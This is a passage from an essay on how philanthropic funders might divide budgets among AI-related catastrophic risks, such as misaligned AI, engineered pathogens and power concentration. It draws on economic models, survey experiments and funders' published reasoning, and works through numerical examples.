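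Thorstad concludes from this that a high existential risk weakens the case for working to reduce it unless the risk soon falls, although people who want more of this work often argue that the risk is very high. They can avoid this problem by accepting what Ord and others call the time of perils, the idea that the risk is high now but will soon drop and stay low. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one, each percentage point cut from the present risk adds ten centuries instead of five years. Thorstad thinks there are good reasons to doubt this idea and notes that much of the case for work on existential risk may depend on it.

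Economists have found something similar in models of how people weigh the present against the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, separate the risk that one person dies from the risk that everyone does. People can partly or fully make up for the first by having children, but nothing makes up for the second. A higher risk of extinction therefore makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. This result concerns what people would want to do, so someone who thinks people ought to care more about the future could accept it as a warning.

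The risk in later centuries also usually makes little difference to a funder choosing among AI pathways. It shortens the future that a misaligned AI would destroy or a permanent dictator would spoil, so it lowers the value of preventing either by a similar proportion. It does little to reduce the value of preventing a pandemic that kills a billion people but leaves the world able to recover, because most of that harm falls on people alive at the time.

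If the billion victims lose 40 years each, the pandemic destroys 40 billion life-years whatever happens later. With a population of 10 billion, extinction destroys 100 trillion life-years if the later risk is 1 percent per century, which is 2,500 times as many. If the later risk is 20 percent per century, extinction destroys 5 trillion, or 125 times as many. Extinction is still far worse, but a funder who expects the higher risk has only one-twentieth as much reason to put preventing extinction ahead of preventing recoverable disasters.

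### How people divide a budget between extinction risks

The survival product gives an exact rule for dividing money between risks under simple conditions. Elga and colleagues assume that every dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by the same amount. If a risk receives a share v of the budget, the chance of surviving it rises from s to s + a × v. They call a the risk's addressability, which is the gain from spending the whole budget on that risk. The rule depends on the ratio s/a, which they call complacency. Complacency is low when people are unlikely to survive the risk or when money does a lot to reduce it.

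The funder should start with the risk that has the lowest ratio. As money goes in, s rises, and so does the ratio. Once it matches the next-lowest ratio, the funder should divide the remaining money so that the two rise together, and so on until the budget runs out. If k risks end up with money and their average starting ratio is c̄, risk i receives

vᵢ = 1/k + (c̄ − cᵢ),

where cᵢ is its own starting ratio. Everyone starts from an equal share, 1/k, and gets more or less depending on how far its ratio is from the average.

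Suppose a funder has $100 million and faces three risks. Humanity has a 30 percent chance of surviving A, 54 percent for B and 80 percent for C. Spending the whole budget on one risk would add 30 points for A, 36 for B or 10 for C. Dividing each survival chance by the points added gives ratios of 1, 1.5 and 8, so A and B receive money and C gets nothing. A's ratio is 0.25 below the average of the first two, 1.25, so A gets half the budget plus another 25 percent, for a total of 75 percent. B gets the remaining 25 percent.

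| Budget for A, B and C | Survive A | Survive B | Survive C | Survive all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 30% | 54% | 80% | 13.0% |
| Equal thirds | 40% | 66% | 83.3% | 22.0% |
| Everything on B | 30% | 90% | 80% | 21.6% |
| $75 million, $25 million, $0 | 52.5% | 63% | 80% | 26.5% |

Putting all the money into B is the worst of the three allocations, even though B offers the biggest reduction per dollar. An equal split also does badly, because a third of the money goes to C, where it achieves little.

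Elga and colleagues tested whether people find the best division. They recruited American adults online, and 2,072 completed the study and passed an attention check. Each person played the director of an organisation dividing a hypothetical $100 million among three disasters to minimise the chance that any of them would happen. The instructions gave the probability of each disaster and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability. Each person did six of 120 different tasks.

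People spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured this with entropy, which for three risks is 0 if all the money goes to one and about 1.10 if each gets a third. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, while people's allocations averaged 1.03. A split of $50 million, $30 million and $20 million has an entropy of 1.03, compared with about 0.82 for $60 million, $35 million and $5 million. Averaging might explain some of the gap, since the comparison appears to use the mean allocation for each task. If one person puts everything on the first risk and another puts everything on the second, their mean allocation is an even split between the two.

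There is better evidence that people made a more specific mistake by paying too little attention to the chance of surviving each risk. They rightly gave more money to risks that money could reduce. Elga and colleagues fitted a formula to people's allocations, with one weight for each consideration. The weight on addressability was 2.39, fairly close to the 2.98 that best matched the ideal allocations. The weight on the survival chance was 0.97, about a quarter of the 3.63 that best matched them.

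Changing the presentation didn't help. The first 783 participants read about reductions in the chance of disaster, and another 797 read about increases in the chance of avoiding it. The remaining 492 also saw how many times the full budget would multiply that chance, which is almost the answer to the problem. In this last group, 59 percent of recruits failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the others, and those who passed did no better at dividing the money.

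The participants were members of the public, and the tasks used random numbers that made many of the disasters very likely, so the results don't show that foundations spread their money too evenly. At realistic levels of risk, ignoring the survival chance makes very little difference.

A second experiment, reported in *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, used smaller risks. Participants played 100 rounds, each with a 2.5, 5 or 10 percent risk of losing their whole bonus and being unable to earn more. They could pay a small sum to halve the risk in that round. They paid too much to reduce the small risks and too little to reduce the larger ones, so they went "extinct" more often than they needed to. Halving a 10 percent risk removes 5 percentage points, while halving a 2.5 percent risk removes 1.25, so participants missed an obvious difference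 in the size of the reduction rather than the subtler effect that Elga and colleagues studied.

Elga and colleagues recommend that advisers present complete budgets for comparison, each labelled with the overall chance that any catastrophe happens, as in the table above. These would replace lists of individual projects with their risk reduction per dollar. The study didn't test this format, but it would probably help because decision-makers wouldn't have to do the multiplication themselves.

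It would be less useful to a real foundation, whose choices barely change the total. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent from misaligned AI and 3 percent from pathogens, and $100 million would take 0.1 percentage points off the first or 0.08 off the second. The total risk would be 12.60 percent if all the money went to misalignment, 12.63 percent if it all went to pathogens, and 12.62 percent if it were split equally. A board could easily treat these totals as the same, although the best budget reduces the risk by about a third more than the worst. The board might do better to compare the reductions in total risk, which are 0.097 points for misalignment and 0.072 for pathogens.

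In this example, the rule puts the whole $100 million into misalignment because the ratios are 900 and about 1,200, and the budget is far too small to make them equal. This result depends on assuming that every dollar achieves as much as the last, which Elga and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Returns usually diminish, which is a much better reason to divide a small budget than anything in the survival product. The choice is also sensitive to the estimates. If the money could reduce the pathogen risk by 0.11 points instead of 0.08, all of it should go to pathogens.

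### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The survival product assumes that any one catastrophe ends everything. If people survive but are much poorer, facing a second catastrophe can make preventing the first more valuable. The economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) show this in *Averting Catastrophes* with two disasters that are certain to happen unless society pays to stop them. Each would halve future consumption, which is everything people buy and use. Preventing either one means giving up 35 percent of consumption, now and in the future.

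Martin and Pindyck measure welfare in a way that makes a loss hurt more when people are already poor. If consumption is C₀ now and C₁ later, welfare is

V = −(1/C₀ + 1/C₁),

so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

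The best choice is to prevent exactly one, even though the two disasters are identical and each seems worth preventing on its own. With both threats present, people would give up to 40 percent of their consumption to remove one, and doing so costs only 35 percent. But they would give up only 60 percent to remove both, not 80. After paying for the first, they are poorer, and removing the second is worth only a third of what they have left, which is less than the 35 percent it costs.

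If there were only one disaster, people would give up 33 percent to prevent it. A second disaster raises this to 40 percent, which is the opposite of what happens with extinction. The figure rises because a disaster does more harm to people who are already poor. Halving consumption from 1 to 0.5 lowers that period's welfare from −1 to −2, a loss of 1. If the other disaster has already halved consumption, the same event takes it from 0.5 to 0.25 and lowers welfare from −2 to −4, a loss of 2, even though it destroys only half as much consumption.

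Extinction leaves no survivors to be poorer, so a vaccine would be worth nothing if misaligned AI had already killed everyone. Something similar applies to individuals' own deaths. In *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001) find that, under reasonable assumptions, people will pay less to reduce one risk of dying if they also face others. The effect can be substantial when the other risks are large, but there is almost no effect when they are small, much as in Elga's calculation.

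Even for catastrophes that leave survivors, Martin and Pindyck's result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion, which is 2 in the example. Background risk makes prevention more valuable only if relative risk aversion is above 1. At exactly 1, halving consumption hurts the poor and the rich equally, so the second disaster doesn't change the value of preventing the first. Martin and Pindyck report that research in finance and macroeconomics usually puts relative risk aversion between 2 and 5.

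A pandemic that kills part of the population is also a catastrophe of this second kind. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) extend their model to a disaster that kills people but leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged. They estimate that society should be willing to permanently give up more than 10 percent of its consumption to avoid major pandemics, and that this figure would be substantially lower without the separate threat of an economic collapse.

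When AI becomes more dangerous, the same biosecurity project can become more or less valuable, depending on what AI might do. Preventing a pandemic that would kill millions matters more if AI might wreck the economy, but less if AI might kill everyone. Even in the second case, the people saved from the pandemic would gain the years before the AI catastrophe.

How much a risk of permanent dictatorship lowers the value of preventing extinction depends on how bad the dictatorship would be. Cutting an extinction risk by x is worth x times the expected value of the future that follows. A 50 percent chance of extinction from another source halves that value. A 50 percent chance of permanent dictatorship lowers it by 5 percent if the dictatorship removes a tenth of the value of each life, and by 45 percent if it removes nine-tenths. A funder who combines both outcomes into one p(doom) and uses the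 total as the background risk will therefore undervalue work against extinction, unless the dictatorship is as bad as extinction.

The other result, that society should sometimes not prevent a catastrophe even when prevention seems worth the cost, applies only when prevention is expensive enough to make everyone noticeably poorer. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so a $100 million grant is less than a millionth of annual output. Martin and Pindyck agree that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for projects that small, as long as there aren't too many of them.

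The interaction between risks might matter for governments, because a long halt to AI development could cost several percent of future income if AI would otherwise have raised growth by a lot. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, which uses a risk aversion of 3, people would give up 60 percent of consumption to prevent one catastrophe and 20 percent to prevent another. Preventing the first costs 20 percent and preventing the second costs 10 percent. Society should prevent only the first, even though both seem clearly worthwhile, because once it has done so, preventing the second is worth only 4.3 percent of the remaining consumption.

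Smaller costs can also add up. Suppose there are many catastrophes, and preventing each one is worth 2 percent of consumption but costs 1.5 percent. Society should prevent 17 of them if its risk aversion is 2, but only 6 if it is 4. Governments also can't safely start with the worst catastrophe and work down the list. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes where preventing the first has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost, yet the best policy is to prevent only the other two. A government considering several expensive AI policies would have to compare whole packages, which is close to what Elga and colleagues recommend for different reasons.

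### Pathways that strike in the same futures

Both the survival product and Martin and Pindyck's main model assume the catastrophes are independent. AI pathways probably aren't, since they share drivers such as a race between developers. Ordinary risks are often linked too. *Optimal Prevention for Multiple Risks* (2017) gives the examples of roof damage, which often comes with flooding, and workplace injuries, which are negatively correlated with credit risk.

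To see how much this matters, suppose misaligned AI and an AI-made pathogen each have a 20 percent chance of causing extinction. The value of removing one of them depends on how often both would strike in the same possible future:

| Chance that both would strike | Chance of survival now | Gain from removing one | Gain from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (never together) | 60% | 20 points | 40 points |
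| 4% (independent) | 64% | 16 points | 36 points |
| 10% (often together) | 70% | 10 points | 30 points |
| 20% (always together) | 80% | 0 points | 20 points |

Removing the pathogen saves only the futures in which misaligned AI wouldn't have killed everyone anyway. The gain is therefore

P(pathogen) − P(pathogen and misaligned AI).

In the bottom row, removing only one risk gains nothing. A biosecurity team that took the risk from AI as given would correctly conclude that its work could save nobody in the long run, and a misalignment team that took the biological risk as given would conclude the same. Together they could raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points. In every row except the first, removing both risks adds more than the sum of the separate gains, and the difference equals the chance that both would strike. This gives a single programme an advantage even when each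 project addresses only one risk, because its staff can fund work on both risks together.

Overlap also makes broad measures look better. Suppose the two catastrophes always strike together because both result from a race. Preventing a tenth of those races would raise the chance of survival by 2 points, while preventing only a tenth of the pathogens wouldn't raise it. If the two catastrophes never strike together, each point cut from either risk adds a full point to the chance of survival, however large the other risk is.

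Misaligned takeover and AI-enabled dictatorship may be close to that extreme, since a dictator needs AI that obeys. But in that case, we probably can't assume that reducing one risk leaves the other unchanged. Out of every 10 futures that an alignment project saves from a takeover, 3 might become permanent dictatorships. If a dictatorship is half as bad as a takeover, the project is worth 15 percent less than if none of them did.

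The average overlap may still be misleading for a particular grant, because projects don't work equally well in every future. In the third row of the table, half of the futures with a deadly pathogen also contain a deadly misaligned AI. A vaccine programme that depends on working factories and cooperative governments might succeed mainly in calmer futures, where the pathogen is the only threat. Each percentage point of pathogen risk it removes could then add nearly a full point to humanity's chance of survival. Emergency shelters stocked for a pandemic during an all-out AI race might work mainly in the futures with both threats, where they would protect people from the pathogen but not from the AI.

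## How should a budget be divided among the pathways?

In theory, a funder should move money between pathways until the last dollar spent on each does the same amount of good. If the last dollar spent on misaligned AI does more good than the last dollar spent on pathogens, moving a dollar from pathogens to misaligned AI increases the total good done. Returns usually diminish because a sensible funder pays for the best projects first, so each move narrows the gap. A pathway should get nothing if even its best project does less good per dollar than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

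Some large funders try to work this way, including Coefficient Giving, an American organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes its traditional approach as trying to equalise marginal returns within its cause areas and sometimes across them.

### A worked example

Suppose a funder has $140 million to divide among three pathways, and spending x million dollars on a pathway does k√x units of good. Here k is 3 for misaligned AI, 2 for AI-made pathogens and 1 for power concentration. These values are invented. Arms races come later because calming a race helps mostly by reducing the other risks.

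An extra million dollars does about k/(2√x) units of good. This amount is the same for every pathway when x is proportional to k², so the funder should divide the money in the ratio 9 : 4 : 1.

| Split | Misaligned AI | Pathogens | Power concentration | Units of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | $90 million | $40 million | $10 million | 44.3 |
| Equal | $46.7 million | $46.7 million | $46.7 million | 41.0 |
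| Everything on the first | $140 million | $0 | $0 | 35.5 |

Under the equal split, the last million spent on misaligned AI does 0.22 units of good and the last million spent on power concentration does 0.07, so moving a million from power concentration to misaligned AI gains about 0.15 units. Under the best split, the last million spent on each pathway does 0.16 units of good.

The equal split does 7 percent less good than the best split, while putting everything on the strongest pathway does 20 percent less. A funder who ranks the pathways backwards and spends $10 million, $40 million and $90 million gets 31.6 units, which is worse than either. So an equal split is a reasonable choice for someone with very little idea of the returns.

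The best split also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, guessed in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that, beyond a certain point, giving ten times as much to a cause like AI risk would accomplish only about twice as much. If returns followed a square root, it would accomplish 3.2 times as much. If Karnofsky's guess held at every level of spending, the best split in the example would be more even, at roughly $79 million, $44 million and $16 million.

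Karnofsky expected strongly diminishing returns once a cause received more than tens of millions of dollars a year. That now looks too pessimistic for AI. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that in 2026 the organisation was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety and related work, and that its main constraint was staff time. The point where returns fall sharply can evidently move as a field grows, so a funder should re-estimate it every year or two.

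The smooth curves in the example leave out start-up costs. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its best grants became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or more or less built the organisation themselves. Until then there was nothing to fund, so a funder looking for the best use of the next dollar would have passed over the idea. Someone has to take responsibility for a whole problem and ask what $20 million could build, as well as what the next $100,000 could buy. Coefficient Giving is moving in this direction, but it warns that funders who think they have all the answers start treating grantees like subcontractors.

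### How headings distort the split

The rule applies to all the money spent on a pathway, whoever provides it. Suppose the values of k are unchanged and other funders already spend $100 million on misaligned AI, $9 million on pathogens and $1 million on power concentration. A new funder with $30 million should give $23 million to pathogens, $7 million to power concentration and nothing to misaligned AI, even though misaligned AI has the highest k.

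A combined score for "AI safety" is accurate only if new money is divided among the pathways in the same proportions as existing money. Here, another million dollars would achieve about 0.32 units on pathogens or 0.41 on power concentration, both more than the 0.3 it would achieve in a health programme. But the combined score is 0.17, so a board using it would conclude that AI safety is well funded and prefer the health programme.

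The board could also make the opposite mistake by looking at average returns. The existing $110 million produces 37 units of good, or 0.34 per million, which makes AI safety look better than health. But if the board then adds $1 million to the largest programme, misaligned AI, it gains only 0.15 units.

Attention within AI safety seems to be very uneven. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, estimates in *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while the number for many other AI risks is in the tens. A small headcount on one pathway is a good reason to check it before calling the whole field crowded, but it doesn't prove that the pathway is a good use of money, because there may be little that anyone can usefully do.

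Averages can hide even larger differences between projects. 80,000 Hours describes data on health treatments in which the best were about 10 times as cost-effective as the mean and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. Errors in the original analysis exaggerated the top result, but after corrections the best treatments were still far more cost-effective than average. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI safety projects. If their cost-effectiveness varies by a similar amount, choosing good projects within a pathway could easily matter more than how the budget is split between pathways.

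If a foundation gives each named pathway an equal share, its budget depends on how the list of pathways is written. In the example with $140 million, equal shares for three pathways do 41.0 units of good. If someone splits power concentration into "coups by insiders" and "surveillance states", each of the four headings gets $35 million, so half of the money goes to power concentration, the pathway with the lowest returns. The total falls to 37.9, although the risks haven't changed.

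An equal share is most wasteful when a pathway has no useful projects. If k were zero for power concentration, the three-way equal split would do 34.2 units of good, compared with 42.7 if the funder divided the money between the other two pathways.

### Should a donor back only the best option?

In *Giving your all*, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argues that most donors shouldn't diversify. He considers someone who plans to give to both the aid charity CARE and the American Cancer Society. If they learned that somebody else had just given to CARE, they would not normally switch their own CARE gift to cancer research. But their own first gift leaves CARE in the same position as a stranger's gift would, so if CARE was the best use of their first $100, it is still the best use of their second. Landsburg suspects that people often spread their donations because giving to several causes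 feels good.

The mathematics is short. *The one charity theorem* assumes that the total good u depends smoothly on the amounts x₁, …, xₙ that a donor gives to n charities. For small amounts,

u(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ u(0) + (∂u/∂x₁)x₁ + … + (∂u/∂xₙ)xₙ.

Each dollar given to charity i adds ∂u/∂xᵢ, so the donor should give everything to the charity where this is largest. Splitting is harmless if charities tie exactly for the largest value, but ties are very unlikely.

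Whether a budget is small enough to give to a single pathway depends on the pathway. In the example where others spend $100 million, $9 million and $1 million, an extra dollar does the most good on power concentration until total spending there reaches $2.25 million. At that point, its marginal return equals that of pathogens. So anyone with less than $1.25 million should give it all to power concentration, and anyone with more should split the money. This is the main exception to Landsburg's argument. *Philanthropic diversification*, an overview of the debate, notes that the exception applies to very large gifts and also to gifts to very small charities. A fairly rich donor could give too little to affect returns in malaria prevention but enough to affect them in a neglected area of AI safety.

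Uncertainty about the facts can change which option is best for a small donor, but it doesn't change the argument for giving everything to that option. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 40 percent chance that work on power concentration achieves nothing. Its expected return falls from 0.5 units per million to 0.3, below the 0.33 for work on pathogens. The donor should then give everything to work on pathogens, because splitting the money would still do less expected good.

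Many small donors following the same advice could together overfund one option. They can avoid this by giving to a pooled fund, whose managers see the total and divide it as a large funder would.

### Hedging across timelines

Nobody knows when AI will become powerful enough to transform the world, and projects take different amounts of time to produce results. The uncertainty about timing is factual and will eventually be resolved, but in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that funders can't wait until then because only the crudest responses will still be available. His median date for this transformation is 2038, and he gives an 80 percent chance that it happens between 3 and 100 years from now.

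Ord recommends that governments and academics hedge against the early arrival of transformative AI by giving it somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone too far in this direction. He thinks they undervalue new research fields and organisations, which take years to build. A book also takes about five years to have much effect, but it keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have, because Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI arriving within that time.

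The marginal rule suggests how much hedging makes sense. Suppose a funder has one set of projects that helps only if transformative AI arrives within five years and another that helps only if it arrives later, both with square-root returns. With a 1 in 5 chance of early arrival, the best share for the first set depends on how much more a given sum achieves if AI does arrive early:

| Achievement if AI arrives early, compared with late | Best share for early-arrival projects |
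|---|---|
| The same | 6% |
| Twice as much | 20% |
| Four times as much | 50% |

Giving early arrival a larger share of the budget than its 20 percent probability is therefore right only if money does over twice as much good in that case. In practice, many projects help in both cases, which makes the split less important. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* puts US government policy work in that group. Policy work inside AI companies can help even if AI arrives very soon, whereas Chinese domestic policy matters more if AI arrives later.

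Timelines also affect the choice between pathways. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, separates work that prevents an AI takeover from work that makes the future better if there is no takeover, such as preventing AI-enabled coups:

value of takeover work = (cut in takeover risk) × (value of the future without a takeover)

value of other work = (improvement in that future) × (chance of avoiding a takeover)

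The note compares worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought uses two researchers' estimates to calculate that the future without a takeover is worth about 30 to 50 percent more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. Cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

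Forethought thinks that experienced people who can start immediately probably meet this test. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Forethought therefore suggests that funders of takeover work focus on scenarios closer to 2035. For the other kind of work, it tentatively suggests 2045, because if AI arrives late, a takeover is less likely to make that work pointless.

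If Forethought is right, funders who hedge across timelines also partly hedge across pathways, since money meant for late arrival would go disproportionately to power concentration. This is a fragile basis for a budget. One of the two researchers put the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22 percent in the 2027 case and 7 percent in the 2045 case, so the danger may be greatest when there is least time to work on it. The researchers also say that a different timeline could have come out best if they had made their estimates on another day.

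Coefficient Giving hedges against uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. Most of its AI teams cover a theme and prepare for a range of timelines, while a separate team works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. This seems sensible because urgent projects can get attention without the funder having to tie every grant to a particular arrival date.

### Diversifying across values

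Karnofsky's case for diversification starts with disagreements between "worldviews", which are larger than the disagreement over timelines. He uses the word for a set of highly debatable beliefs, perhaps about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty, that favours one kind of giving. Open Philanthropy put substantial money behind each worldview it found very plausible, and Karnofsky gave several reasons for doing so.

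One reason to spread the money is diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one is five times as good to fund as each of the others. Funding all ten equally does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good. Putting everything into the best one gives it ten times the money but, on Karnofsky's guess, does only twice as much good as its equal share would, or 10 units. If that guess holds at every scale, the marginal rule does better than either, giving the best worldview about 53 percent of the money for a total of 15.7 units. Backing only the best worldview does more good than an equal split if it is more than nine times as good as each of the others, and Karnofsky accepts that a large enough difference would outweigh diminishing returns.

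This calculation needs a common unit of good, which people with different values may not have. Karnofsky therefore offers a second argument, in which people with different values make an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. They might well agree that whoever ends up with far more money will put some of it into the others' causes. If the rich person would otherwise spend ten times as much on their own cause for twice the benefit, sharing reduces what they achieve for that cause by at most half, while the others gain a great deal.

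Open Philanthropy explained in 2018 that averaging across values is difficult because the result depends on the unit of measurement. Someone unsure whether chickens matter morally can reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they measure everything in human lives or in chicken lives.

The same problem affects AI pathways. In the earlier example, a permanent dictatorship was 0.8 times as bad as a billion deaths if only people alive today count, and 10.8 times as bad if everyone counts, including people who would never be born. Suppose a funder gives each view a 50 percent chance of being right.

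- Using a billion deaths as the unit, a dictatorship is on average (0.8 + 10.8)/2 = 5.8 times as bad.
- Using a dictatorship as the unit, a billion deaths are on average (1/0.8 + 1/10.8)/2 = 0.67 times as bad, which makes the dictatorship about 1.5 times as bad.

The funder's beliefs are the same in both calculations, but the relative importance of preventing a dictatorship differs by a factor of almost four. Better forecasts wouldn't remove this difference, because it comes from a disagreement about what matters.

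Some philosophers think there is a right way to make such comparisons. Coefficient Giving doubts this, though its *Worldview Diversification*, a newer account of the policy, acknowledges that these doubts are controversial. Coefficient Giving now considers them the most compelling argument for diversifying, and generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview. It accepts that its giving therefore won't maximise good by any single standard.

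None of this requires a fixed share for each AI pathway. Coefficient Giving has four worldviews, which cover global health, catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animals. All the AI pathways could fit within the catastrophic risk worldview. A funder who is torn about values could instead divide the AI money by values, with one part for protecting people alive today, which might go mostly to pandemic defences, and another for protecting the long-term future, which might go mostly to work on the risks of misaligned AI and permanent dictatorship. The funder could spend each part on any pathway and combine them to pay for a single project.

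That is close to the system Open Philanthropy described in 2018. It planned to divide its money into "buckets", each with its own standard for deciding whether to make a grant or save the money. Its staff wanted flexible boundaries. If an opportunity was unusually good by one worldview's standards, they thought it was worth giving up a modest amount of ordinary good by the others' standards to pay for it. A funder might, for example, lend money from the share reserved for present people to the long-term share during a brief chance to pass an important law.

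Working on several causes also keeps options open. Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's favourite worldview to change over time and wanted experienced staff ready in several fields. This argument applies well to AI pathways because the evidence about them changes quickly. But Karnofsky didn't think worldview diversification made sense for someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or for someone very confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

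### Risk aversion

Some funders accept a lower expected benefit in return for a better chance of achieving something. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* begins with a choice between a 99 percent chance of saving 10 people and a 1 percent chance of saving 1,200. The second saves more people on average, 12 compared with 9.9, but many people prefer the first. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, distinguishes three attitudes:

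- **Avoiding the worst.** The funder gives extra weight to preventing terrible outcomes, such as extinction.
- **Making a difference.** The funder especially dislikes spending money that achieves nothing or does harm.
- **Avoiding ambiguity.** The funder is wary of projects whose chances of success are themselves very uncertain.

The researchers modelled two hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk. The "risky" one has a higher expected benefit but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. The "conservative" one is the reverse. The table shows results for projects whose effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years, next to the Against Malaria Foundation. The scores are powers of ten, so 5 means at least 100,000 units of benefit per $1,000, and −5 means a similar amount of harm. The units differ between columns.

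| Attitude to risk | Risky project | Conservative project | Against Malaria Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Avoiding the worst, moderate | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Making a difference, moderate | −5 | −3 | 1 |
| Avoiding ambiguity, strong | −5 | 4 | 1 |

A funder who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes has good reason to work on existential risk, while one who mainly wants to make a difference might prefer to fund bed nets. For a funder who dislikes ambiguity, the type of project matters most.

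Many of the inputs are guesses, and the models leave out both diminishing returns and diversification, so a funder can't use the scores to set a budget. The scores also don't show which AI pathway is best. The most useful lesson is that an ambiguity-averse funder could support every pathway and still avoid the riskiest projects within each.

Evidence can help a funder judge whether a project will work, but how much to mind the risk of failure is closer to a question of values. Karnofsky argued that a funder should usually aim to be neutral about risk, because a foundation that achieves nothing suffers no penalty comparable to an investor's bankruptcy. This seems right for a funder who cares more about the world than about its own record. If every funder avoided long shots, nobody would fund some of the projects with the highest expected benefit.

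Spreading money across several projects still has a practical benefit. If a funder backs ten independent projects that each have a 10 percent chance of success, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Karnofsky points out that this makes it easier to learn whether the funder's judgement is good. AI pathways share causes, so the successes and failures of projects on different pathways may be linked, and spreading money across them probably gives less reassurance than it would if they were independent.

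*Most donors get risk wrong*, by a donation adviser, criticises many donors for keeping their wealth in a single company's stock and giving only to the charities with the strongest evidence. It recommends safer investments and a wider, riskier range of grants. The investment advice is particularly relevant to people who became rich from AI, because a crash in AI shares could wipe out their giving on every pathway at once.

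### Comparing the three budgets

The introduction described three ways to organise the money: one programme, a separate programme for each pathway, or one programme with a guaranteed minimum for each. These options differ most when the evidence changes. Suppose the funder starts with the best split of $140 million, and then the returns reverse, so that k becomes 1 for misaligned AI, 2 for pathogens and 3 for power concentration.

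| Budget | Returns as expected | Returns reverse and money moves | Returns reverse and money stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| One programme | 44.3 | 44.3 | 31.6 |
| One programme, at least $20 million per pathway | 44.0 | 44.0 | 34.7 |
| Separate programmes with $90, $40 and $10 million | 44.3 | Not possible | 31.6 |
| Separate programmes with equal budgets | 41.0 | Not possible | 41.0 |

One programme does best if its staff notice when the returns on the pathways reverse and act on it. Separate programmes with unequal budgets do just as well at first but lose over a quarter of their value after the reversal. A board could change their budgets, but it would have to take money from people who have already hired staff and made promises to grantees. Equal budgets avoid the worst result but also rule out the best one.

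A modest guaranteed minimum lowers the total by only 0.3 units when the forecasts are right, and raises it by 3.1 if the returns have reversed and nobody notices. Larger minimums lower the original total further, to 42.2 with $40 million reserved for each pathway. If nothing useful can be done about power concentration, even the $20 million minimum lowers the total from 42.7 to 39.5.

A minimum for each pathway can improve on a single programme only if the programme's staff misjudge the returns. Machine learning researchers might, for example, overlook good ideas about constitutional law. A board that trusts its staff to judge every pathway well doesn't need a minimum.

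It may be better to reserve staff for each pathway than to reserve money. Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy gained a great deal from having one person work full-time on a cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give informed feedback, and that adding more people usually helped much less. A foundation could employ at least one specialist per pathway and let their proposals compete for nearly all of the money. A pathway with poor projects would then cost little more than a few salaries, and someone would be ready to spend more if its prospects improved. This looks especially attractive when staff time is scarcer than money, as Coefficient Giving says it is.

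Separate programmes also need a common fund for broad measures, such as calming a race between developers, which each programme would otherwise undervalue. The marginal rule can set the fund's size if staff count the benefits on every pathway. Suppose broad measures do a total of 2√x units of good, which adds to the good done by spending on the three original pathways. The common fund should then get about $31 million of the $140 million. If staff look at only one pathway and so credit a broad measure with a quarter of its benefits, the fund gets about $2.5 million. A single programme can avoid this mistake without a separate fund, provided its staff add up all the effects of each proposal.

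Any minimum reserved for a pathway should have an end date. A pooled fund run by Giving What We Can, a non-profit that encourages people to donate, shows how this could work. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, donations received before October 2026 would go to two specialist funds, each of which planned one final round of grants late in the year. The allocation of later donations would depend on new evaluations. Giving What We Can was considering a nuclear weapons fund for part of that money, but didn't want to rely on a single route to reducing catastrophic risk. A foundation could similarly let each pathway's minimum lapse after two years unless the pathway's specialist can show that the last dollar spent there did about as much good as it would have done elsewhere.

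## Does the way risks are grouped change what people spend on them?

If each pathway gets an equal share, the budget depends on how the list of pathways is written. Experiments have found a similar effect when people can divide the money however they like. People tend towards equal shares for whatever categories they see, so the same recipients get different amounts depending on how they are grouped. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) named this effect partition dependence in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*.

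### Dividing money across arbitrary categories

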